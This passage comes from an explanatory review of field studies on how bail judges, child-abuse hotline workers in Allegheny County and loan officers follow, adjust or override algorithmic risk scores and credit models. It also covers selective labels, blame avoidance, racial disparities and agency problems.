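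Angelova and colleagues then looked at how judges reacted to hearings in which the defendant had been arrested for homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial at home. Such a case gives a judge little reason to think differently about the next, unrelated defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points, mainly because they jailed more people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The rates then returned to normal. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and rose by 0.2 among high-skill judges. Each of these figures has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the evidence for a difference between the groups is only suggestive.

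Twenty-eight of the judges completed a survey about how they decide whether to require money bail. High-skill judges and the others gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses, but high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, and less to demographic facts, especially race. These answers fit the court records, but the sample is small and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

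### Testing the assumptions

The extrapolation could be wrong if misconduct rises faster or slower than the line predicts as judges approach full release. This risk is limited because many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far. As a check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and used upper and lower limits for the remaining defendants. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

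Judges may have aims other than minimising misconduct. A judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may want to keep a single parent at home. If the analysis leaves out something the judge values, a deliberate choice can look like a mistake, which economists call the omitted payoff problem.

Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law allows judges only one aim. Their results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones as misconduct. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A concern for racial equality doesn't explain the results either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants with the same true risk, but these were more often accurate judges than inaccurate ones. Within groups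 defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

These checks can't rule out that judges have aims that vary from case to case, such as sparing someone who would lose a job. The law in this city forbids judges to consider such things for their own sake, so the algorithm still serves the legal aim better, but the judges aren't necessarily bad at predicting. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes work by Ashesh Rambachan that makes weaker assumptions about what judges value. Using different bail data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This measures something different from whether judges do worse than an algorithm, but it shows how much such results can depend on what researchers assume about judges'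 aims.

### How a recommendation gives judges cover

Judges also have reason to think about their reputations. If they release someone who commits a serious crime, the public may blame them, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A recommendation to release can shift some of that blame onto whoever wrote it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea in Kentucky, where judges had access to risk levels before they received any recommendations. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and often mentioned whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

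After this change, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. This suggests that judges did not use recommendations only as information about risk, because the change would then have made little difference to judges who already knew the risk level.

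Albright also compared defendants just above and below the line between moderate and high risk, which lay between 13 and 14 points on the underlying scale. After the law changed, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. A gap of 6.5 percentage points had existed before the law, due to the label "moderate" and differences in criminal records. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the estimated effect of the recommendation, which is large given that only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail.

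The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the change may have come from judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright concludes that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges, even though any judge would have recognised them as low risk without being told.

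The results fit the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have treated the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or followed it to avoid giving a reason. Whichever explanation is right, judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendant. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations.

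Elections also test how judges respond to possible blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon went back to their usual decisions. Public scrutiny made them follow the algorithm more often, but misconduct rates changed little, so their decisions were not noticeably more accurate. Greater fear of blame might also explain why judges were temporarily harsher after a violent case, as Albright suggests, even if their view of the defendants' risk hadn't changed.

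### A randomised trial of showing judges the score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) randomly varied whether judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score, which none of the research above did. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It combines a defendant's age with facts about their criminal history, and a local formula turns the result into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Court staff calculated the score for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even. The early data cover 1,891 people, whom the researchers followed for two years.

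The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to test whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have committed misconduct without it, or released someone without bail who then committed misconduct.

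Random assignment helps with the selective labels. Both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would behave well without cash bail. If judges who see the score release more of these people without bail, they must impose unnecessary bail on correspondingly fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in the error rate, but not the rate itself.

Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judges had not seen it and in about 25% when they had. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but it did not improve the error rate. The recommendations alone appeared to do worse than the judges, mainly because following them would have meant cash bail for more people who didn't need it.

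This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than an algorithm. But Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with the recommendations as written, without matching their release rates. The recommendations were for cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas judges who hadn't seen them required it in 25%. A score can rank defendants well and still produce bad recommendations if its designers set the threshold for cash bail too low. The Dane County judges may also have known more about each defendant, because lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

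In a newer trial in Utah, the judges were harsher than the recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges made the first bail decision from paper files. Judges who didn't see the recommendation required cash bail against its advice to release in 52.7% of cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it.

Imai and colleagues also question whether risk is the right thing to measure. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but it doesn't predict whether bail would change that. Some high-risk people would commit a new crime whether or not they had to pay, and for others, being held on bail might make a later crime more likely. A judge who correctly identifies the riskiest defendants could still impose bail on people it doesn't help.

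## Child-abuse hotline workers and a score that was sometimes wrong

The bail researchers could compare judges with an algorithm overall but could not identify individual mistaken recommendations. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, brought researchers closer to doing so. From August 2016 until February 2019, the county's system often showed child-abuse hotline workers a different risk score from the one its model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues later obtained both scores for each call and checked which one the workers' decisions matched more closely.

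### The tool and what it predicts

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool affects only the less severe reports. These are mostly of neglect and make up roughly 85% of the total. For each one, a hotline worker talks to the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then reviews the recommendation.

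The records cover earlier reports, court cases, jail stays, public benefits and mental health care, far more than a worker can read during a call. The original tool used two statistical models to summarize them. One estimated the chance that a child would be living away from home after an investigation, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. The software divided the predictions into 20 bands of equal size, so a score of 20 meant the prediction was in the riskiest twentieth. It showed the worker only the highest score that any child in the family received from either model. If an only child scored 17 for removal and 15 for a new report, the worker saw 17.

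The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports, because people may report a family again for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the current score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from the home in that time. Removals depend on investigators and judges as well as on what happens to the child, so the model learns partly from the county's own past decisions.

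### Defaults that need approval to reverse

The default to investigate calls with removal scores of 18 or more dates from 2016. In the original version, a high score for the likelihood of a new report didn't trigger this default, so a worker could see a 19 and still decide whether to investigate.

The county later added a default not to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it changed. From November 2018, the software recommended no investigation if the highest score was below 10 and every child was at least 12 years old. In October 2019, the county extended this to scores of up to 12 and to families whose children were all at least 7. By April 2024, the default to investigate applied only if the household included a child under 16, according to a research review by the Allegheny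 County Department of Human Services. By then, when either default applied, workers saw a label, such as "high-risk protocol", instead of a number.

Closing a high-risk case takes more effort than investigating a low-risk one, because only the closure needs a supervisor's explicit approval. This makes sense if missing a case of serious neglect is worse than an unnecessary investigation, though investigations also burden families. The department's review cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. It also describes interviews in which some workers said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

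### How the scores went wrong

The main fault was in the database queries that supplied the models with facts about each family. For example, a query that should have returned several earlier reports might return zero. A family with a long history then appeared in the data to have little or none, and the model usually gave it too low a score.

In a fuller reanalysis from 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017 in which workers saw a score and were free to decide. The displayed score was too low in 53% of these calls, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most of the differences were small, and some were unrelated to the fault, because the county's information about a family can change after a call. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports. That may be true of large errors, but it is hard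 to reconcile with these counts.

The fault had a bigger effect on the default. The correct scores would have flagged 2,849 of these calls for mandatory investigation, but the software flagged only 891 of them. It also flagged 41 calls that should not have been flagged.

### What workers did with the wrong scores

In their original analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers and supervisors declined to investigate 34% of all flagged calls, but 43% of those flagged by mistake. This suggests that they could partly tell which flags were wrong, even though they needed approval to override one.

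The evidence is weak, however. If the 57% is based on about 41 calls, as in the reanalysis, chance alone could easily move it by 15 percentage points in either direction. The reanalysis also hints at automation bias. Calls with a mistaken flag seemed more likely to lead to an investigation than similar calls without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to find a family in need of services. Neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance. Mistaken flags could have persuaded workers to investigate some families unnecessarily and still have persuaded them less often than correct flags did.

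The evidence about scores that were too low is much better. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. If workers had just followed the score, the two rates would have been the same. When a call should have had a flag, the county investigated it about equally often whether or not the flag appeared. This held even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

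The investigations suggest these decisions were sensible. When the county investigated calls with scores of 11 to 15, it offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. Investigators never saw the scores, so they weren't just agreeing with the tool. Selective labels remain a problem because nobody investigated the calls that workers turned away.

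Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these calls about as often as calls correctly given the same score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest that workers may care more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, and that overly high scores may be harder to recognise. A worker who hears something alarming on the phone has a concrete reason to distrust a low score, but a high score might reflect something in the records that the worker has overlooked.

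### What counts as a wrong score

In these studies, a "wrong" score is mostly one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction and may be wrong about the child, so a worker who overrides it could be right.

This matters most for the flags, because only about 4% of those in the reanalysis were mistaken. Nearly all the overrides must therefore have reversed flags that the tool had calculated correctly. If a correct calculation always meant that the family needed an investigation, these overrides would fall far short of the accuracy condition. To meet it, reviewers would have to reverse mistaken flags at more than 20 times the rate of correct ones, whereas they reversed them at only about 1.3 times the rate. But the correctly calculated flags surely included some families that didn't need an investigation,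 and we can't tell from the fault how many.

The fault also did not affect families at random. A false zero makes a difference only if the family has something on record, so families whose scores were too low probably had longer histories with the county. Workers could see those histories and may have responded to them without noticing anything odd about the score. The results therefore show that workers corrected many of the tool's errors in practice, but not that they recognised them as errors.

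The workers' decisions changed enough when the tool arrived that they probably weren't ignoring it. The share of calls that led to an investigation stayed at about 45%, but among calls whose correct score would have earned a flag, it rose from 58% to 71%. Most of those calls had no flag on the screen because of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the scores shown for these calls were usually still high, and that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history in general.

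### Why workers could catch errors

The workers still had the evidence that the tool was supposed to summarise. When a faulty query left a family's earlier reports out of the model's input, the worker could still find them in the county's records. The worker had also heard the caller, whose words were not part of that input. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access important, as well as many workers' years of experience making the same decisions without a score.

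The order of the work may also have helped. Workers entered the report's details and looked at the family's history before running the tool, so they had usually inspected the case by the time they saw the score. A reviewer who sees the score first may find less reason to look further.

The tool didn't explain its scores or show the data behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have made errors easier or harder to catch. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" might have noticed the mistake at once, or might have trusted the summary and never opened the records.

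Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether workers needed experience without the tool to catch its errors. If they did, workers hired after 2016 should have been worse at it. The study covered 76 workers. Eleven were senior staff who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, 16 were regular staff who started later, and 49 were temporary or occasional workers.

The newer regular staff followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers did. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points among senior workers and 1.1 among newer staff. But all three groups responded to the errors in much the same way. Among calls without a flag, an investigation was more likely when the score on the screen was too low than when the same score was correct. The difference was 14 percentage points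 for senior workers and temporary staff, and 15 for newer staff.

New workers therefore don't seem to have needed experience of the job without a score, at least while they could learn alongside people who had it. Senior workers investigated more often than newer staff at every score, by about 6 percentage points at a typical score of 13. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of this gap. The study didn't test whose decisions were better.

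### The gap between Black and white children

About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. Before the tool, the county was also more likely to investigate those reports. Critics feared that a model trained on such records would widen the gap, and researchers have reached different conclusions about its effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear change. Their reanalysis also worked out what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, with the same number of investigations going to the calls with the highest scores on the screen:

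| | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% investigated | 59% investigated | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62% investigated | 53% investigated | 9 |
| Tool alone | 66% investigated | 51% investigated | 15 |

Cheng and colleagues (2022), a different team from Cheng and Chouldechova, also found that workers' discretion produced smaller disparities than the tool alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. We can still use the comparison to judge what the overrides did, but not to judge whether introducing the tool made things better or worse.

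Rittenhouse and colleagues addressed that question with 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. They compared the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children before and after August 2016, assuming nothing else changed the gap then. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or almost a third. Among reports with the highest risk scores, where the default to investigate usually applied, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about 65%.

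These results conflict less than they seem to. De-Arteaga and colleagues had less than a third as many reports, and their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change of 3 points. They also found that investigations of the highest-risk calls rose slightly more for white children than for Black children, which is consistent with the later study. The overall gap in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly widened again, while the reduction among the highest-risk reports lasted.

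A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black families faced an investigation. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how often the county closed a case without investigating and then removed a child within six months. These apparent misses fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, which suggests that the tool led workers to investigate more high-risk white families they would previously have missed. But in the highest-risk group, investigations that led to no removal also became more common for both races.

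The default seems the most likely reason for the change, because it limits how much an individual worker's judgement can affect the riskiest cases. Albright's research on bail also found that a recommendation can change decisions even when reviewers already know the risk. But the evidence on Allegheny's default is indirect. Rittenhouse and colleagues grouped reports by a recalculated score from a newer version of the model, so some reports in their highest group never triggered the default. It is also hard to explain why, in the earlier study, high-risk calls led to investigations about equally often with and without a visible flag.

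The fault also complicates these comparisons. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores for white children were more often too high, so a Black child and a white child with the same displayed score often had different correct scores. Among calls with the same displayed score, the county investigated those involving Black children 3.5 percentage points more often. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the direction of the error. They caution that race may still affect decisions through the historical records the score relies on.

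Several of these researchers have links to the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built it under contract to the county, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. Chouldechova, who co-wrote the studies of the fault and of workers' experience, had earlier written a paper with Vaithianathan about the tool's development. These links make independent checks more valuable, though they don't make the findings wrong.

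The county also commissioned an outside evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, in which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared the period before the tool with the year after the changes of October 2019. They found that racial differences in investigations and removals generally narrowed and that decisions became modestly more accurate, but they could not separate the tool's effect from those of new policies and the COVID-19 pandemic. For example, removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by about a third, but they fell just as much after abuse reports, for which workers don't use the score.

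### A randomised trial in Colorado

All the Allegheny studies compare different periods or different kinds of calls. Grimon and Mills (2022) instead randomised whether workers in Larimer County, Colorado, had access to a risk score. According to a summary of the trial by Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Hospital injuries are a better measure of children's safety than removals or services, because the child protection agency doesn't decide which children go to hospital.

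The results suggested that the score let workers concentrate on other important details of a report. If so, the workers were doing a different part of the job from the tool, not just checking its answer. The trial also presented the score only as information, so the benefit didn't depend on a default like Allegheny's.

Access to the score also reduced racial disparities, especially among low-risk children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the racial gap in investigations shrank by 50%. However, only 4% of the children involved with the agency in Larimer County were Black, so the trial is a weaker guide to what would happen in a place like Pittsburgh.

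### Workers who don't learn the outcome

Hotline workers in Allegheny County generally didn't learn what happened to a family after they made a recommendation. Investigators worked from regional offices and hotline staff from a central one, so the two groups had little chance to talk. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that this left hotline workers with few opportunities to improve.

A rare exception was when a child died or nearly died, after which staff might learn that they had wrongly turned a report away. Such news never showed that an investigation had been unnecessary, so it could make workers more cautious without making them more accurate, much as some bail judges became harsher after a defendant committed a violent crime.

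A worker who had overridden the tool a hundred times would therefore have little idea how many of those overrides had corrected a mistake. The screen also didn't show the facts behind the score, so workers couldn't easily tell a miscalculated score from one they disagreed with. They still made up for many of the errors the fault caused, though they didn't know about the fault.

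## Loan officers who adjust or reverse a credit model

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could only decide whether to send an investigator. A lender decides whether to lend, but also how much, at what interest rate and for how long, so a loan officer who disagrees with a model can change the terms without reversing the decision. In three of four field studies of lending, people seemed to add something to a model's recommendations. In the fourth, software working alone did better than people working alone.

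### Adjusting, reversing and replacing a model

Suppose a model recommends that a coffee wholesaler let a café owe up to $10,000. An officer with the power to adjust can raise the limit to $12,000 or cut it to $7,000. An officer with only a veto can accept the recommendation or refuse the café credit. The wholesaler could also use either a model or an officer alone, without a check from the other.

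Each arrangement needs its own test. Unlike a reversal, an adjustment can go in the right direction and still do harm. If the model sets the café's limit at $10,000 and the best limit is $15,000, raising it to $13,000 cuts the error from $5,000 to $2,000, but raising it to $22,000 increases the error to $7,000. An adjustment therefore helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the model's error. Comparing an officer and a model that work separately shows which is better alone, but not whether either would improve the other's decisions.

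The usual argument for loan officers is that they have soft information, which is hard to record as numbers, such as a borrower's reputation or a son's willingness to pay his father's debts. Hard information includes income, debts and repayment history. Soft information is a common kind of private information, because a model can't use it until someone turns it into data.

The usual argument against letting loan officers adjust or reverse a credit model is that their interests can differ from the lender's, which is called an agency problem. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved has a reason to approve a weak borrower, even if the officer thinks the risk of default is as high as the model predicts.

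### A slider for changing credit limits

In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the buyer pay later and is usually short-term and interest-free. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 on the chance of paying on time and recommends a credit limit. Some companies followed the recommendation strictly, while others let staff depart from it a little, or with a senior manager's approval.

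At the end of November 2018, about half of the companies, chosen at random, got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended limit, and lenders could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". An email told them to move it if they had their own information about a customer. The other companies still saw only the recommendation.

Credit2B didn't save the slider's settings, so the researchers compared the recommended limits with the amounts lent. According to their 2019 manuscript, *Machine + Man*, the two differed by about 51% in both groups before the experiment. The gap then grew by about 18 percentage points more among companies with the slider. Total lending didn't change noticeably, so these companies must have moved credit from some customers to others. They seem to have made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

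Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among companies with the slider than among the others. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit-rating company, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. The increase in their orders was 68% larger.

Payment improved mainly among private firms without social media accounts, probably the firms the model had the least data on. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private firms with such accounts. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, companies with the slider ended up with worse payers. They may have accepted this risk to win sales, a benefit the model leaves out because it predicts only whether a customer will pay on time. This is the same omitted payoff problem that arose in the bail research.

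There are reasons to doubt the sales result. A 68% larger increase is a very big effect for two months in which total credit didn't grow. The order figures came mainly from customers' own reports and projections. They also covered each lender as a whole, so the researchers couldn't check whether the new orders came from the customers who had received more credit.

Companies without the slider also departed from the recommendations, by about half on average, so the experiment compares companies with more and less freedom to adjust the model's recommendations. It doesn't show how the model would have performed alone. The researchers couldn't observe whether companies with the slider chased late payers harder, though the few they asked said their staffing hadn't changed. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

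Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether the lenders were using soft information. If they were, the biggest changes should have been for long-standing customers, whom they knew best, and for private firms, which publish less about themselves. But the extra departures from the model were concentrated among newer customers and appeared larger for public companies than for private ones. Costello and colleagues reply that lenders research new customers carefully, while the model has few past transactions to learn from.

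Sutherland considers salience, the idea that people act on whatever draws their attention, as an alternative explanation. The slider may have prompted lenders to reconsider credit limits they had previously accepted without much thought. If so, the slider still caused customers to pay more promptly, but a reminder to review the riskiest accounts might have worked just as well.

### Whether a little control makes people use a model

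Letting people adjust a model might help even if their adjustments are useless. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

Letting loan officers make small changes to a model's forecasts could improve accuracy if they would otherwise reject the model. Suppose the model's forecasts are off by 10 points on average and an officer's are off by 20. If the officer rejects the model, the average error is 20. If the officer agrees to use it on condition that they can change each forecast by up to 2 points, the average error can't exceed 12, even if every change is a mistake.

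The slider experiment neither confirms nor refutes this, because all the companies already paid for the model and used it. The researchers therefore could not see whether the slider made anyone more willing to use the model. They measured how far lending departed from the recommendations, and it departed further when lenders had the slider. In the first month, 99% of the companies with the slider increased their departures by more than a fifth, which shows that lenders wanted to make changes. To test the 2018 finding, researchers would need to study lenders who were free to ignore the model and compare how many used it with and without a slider.

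### Car loans approved by people or by software

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States began letting software approve and price loans without a human underwriter. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared the software's results with the underwriters' results. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or an underwriter, with equal probability. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

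The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' and 6.8% less likely to default. In the figures Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, profit was 26.4% on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's, and the software's default rate was 1.6 points lower. The software also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest a year.

Random assignment makes the two sets of applications comparable, but not necessarily the resulting loans. Only about 7% of applications became loans, and the lender competed with other lenders for each borrower. Underwriters who offered lower rates may have attracted different borrowers. The software's higher profit per loan also doesn't prove that it made more money in total, because higher rates can drive customers away.

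The best evidence of an agency problem comes from a rule about loan size. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans worth more than 125% of the car's value and required a higher interest rate. An underwriter who wanted to win the borrower's business could avoid the rule by keeping the loan just below that line. Human underwriters approved riskier borrowers just below the line than the software did, and charged them less. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The software's profit advantage was 7.5 points just below the line, compared with 2.3 points for the other loans in the same analysis. Poor prediction alone would not obviously explain why the underwriters did so much worse at that exact point.

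But incentives don't explain everything. *Rise of the Machines* also reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that people did worse than the software on risky, complex ones. The researchers counted a loan as complex if its default risk was hard to predict, for example because the borrower had a short credit history. The underwriters in this study priced loans using written guidelines on how to weigh facts such as credit score and income, so they may have had little soft information to add.

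This evidence doesn't measure the value of overrides, because no underwriter reviewed the software's decisions. It also doesn't show how the software would perform if the economy changed suddenly. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2026) proposes that lenders keep human underwriters partly as protection against such shocks, which may not appear in a model's training data.

### Explanations that made overrides more selective

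In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), people and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. Evaluators reviewed loan applications with the algorithm's recommendations under four conditions, which combined either limited or rich information about the applicant with either seeing or not seeing the algorithm's reasons.

The experiment changed what the loan officers saw and didn't depend on telling them to be sceptical, although ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Lu, describes them as "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The benefit came from a fairly small number of cases in which the officers corrected a mistake.

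The evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right, when its reasons seemed to contradict one another. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them disagree in the right cases.

The corrections mostly helped good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without adding many bad loans. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators whose way of deciding differed from the algorithm's disagreed with it more, but the joint decisions were no better. Thinking differently from a model may therefore not be enough by itself for a reviewer to improve its decisions.

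These results suggest an answer to the question the Allegheny research left open about explanations. In a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators who had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations made significantly better decisions and showed less gender bias. That makes sense if an explanation is useful mainly as something to check, since a reviewer with few facts about the applicant has little to check it against.

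### A lender that brought its loan officers back

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, has made loan decisions in three ways. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company brought people back partly because regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer cover high risks by charging more. The company also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information seemed more important.

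The researchers studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They did not compare the three periods. For each application, the model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour. The officer can change any part of the recommendation and must write down the reasons.

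On average, officers lent about 162,000 yuan where the model recommended 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and set terms of 25 months instead of 17. In 61% of these loans, the officer had overridden the model's recommendation to refuse.

The company earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have earned 12,109 yuan by following the model, so the officers seem to have added about 1,000 yuan, or 9%. But the results varied widely, and officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

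The estimate of what the model would have earned depends on strong assumptions. In the researchers' example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that half the limit would have meant half the borrowing, which gives the model a profit of 3,491 yuan on a loan of 50,000 yuan. They credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan, although the model's terms would have earned more per yuan lent (7.0% compared with 5.9%). Much of the officers' apparent contribution therefore comes from lending more. Many of the results became weaker when the researchers assumed that a lower limit would reduce borrowing only if the borrower reached it.

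In a discussion of the study, Miao Liu of Boston College objects most strongly to the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate under either set of terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the extra debt causes the borrower to default, the calculation assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too. It therefore leaves out much of the harm the officer did.

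Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay what they had borrowed, which limits this problem. But that is partly because the company pursues debts hard, through relatives, business contacts and the courts, and the profit formula doesn't subtract the cost of collection or the officers' pay.

The data also have a selective labels problem, because privacy law stops the company from keeping records of applicants it refused. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse anyone the model would accept. Liu argues that the missing cases could still make soft information look more useful than it is, since the records include only applicants who made a good enough impression to get a loan.

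### When the officers added or lost profit

The study's comparisons between kinds of loans are more informative than its overall average, because errors in estimating the model's profit matter less if they affect all kinds of loans similarly. The table shows, as a percentage of the amount lent, how much higher or lower the officers' contribution to profit was when each feature was present.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
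|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | +0.46 |
| Officer's notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote unusually long notes | +0.37 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in loans approved that day | −0.70 |
| Borrower already had loans elsewhere | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | −0.48 |
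| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | −0.23 |

The first three features suggest that soft information helps. For example, an officer might learn that a company's debts had risen because the owner was renovating a house, and that the work was finished. The next two suggest agency problems. Officers may be too generous to people from home, and officers who are behind may approve loans just to catch up.

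Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they interpret the losses on borrowers with other loans, and on cases where officers asked for more documents, as algorithm aversion. Having several debts may simply make a borrower harder for a person to judge. Asking to see the original documents is a form of inspection, and officers may do it because they distrust the model or out of ordinary care. The link between these requests and lower profit was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all the features together.

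In July 2024, the company changed how it judged its officers. Until then, each officer had an individually agreed salary and bonus, with no formal measure of loan quality. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains in profit than before, and losses on borrowers from the officer's home province shrank.

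Some problems got worse under the new policy. Officers who were behind their colleagues lost more profit than before, as did those dealing with borrowers who had other loans. At about the same time, the company also separated its approval department from the department that finds borrowers, so the policy may not have caused all of these changes.

### Why the studies disagree

The officers in these studies differed in what they knew that the model did not. The suppliers sometimes dealt regularly with their customers, and the Chinese officers interviewed each applicant, but the American car-loan underwriters had guidelines for weighing standard facts. A gap in the model's data gives people an advantage only if they can fill it from another source, which may explain why people had the advantage on difficult cases in one study and software had it in another. The suppliers with the slider did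 best with firms about which little information was public, whereas the car-loan underwriters did worst on loans whose outcomes were hard to predict, including those to borrowers with short credit histories.

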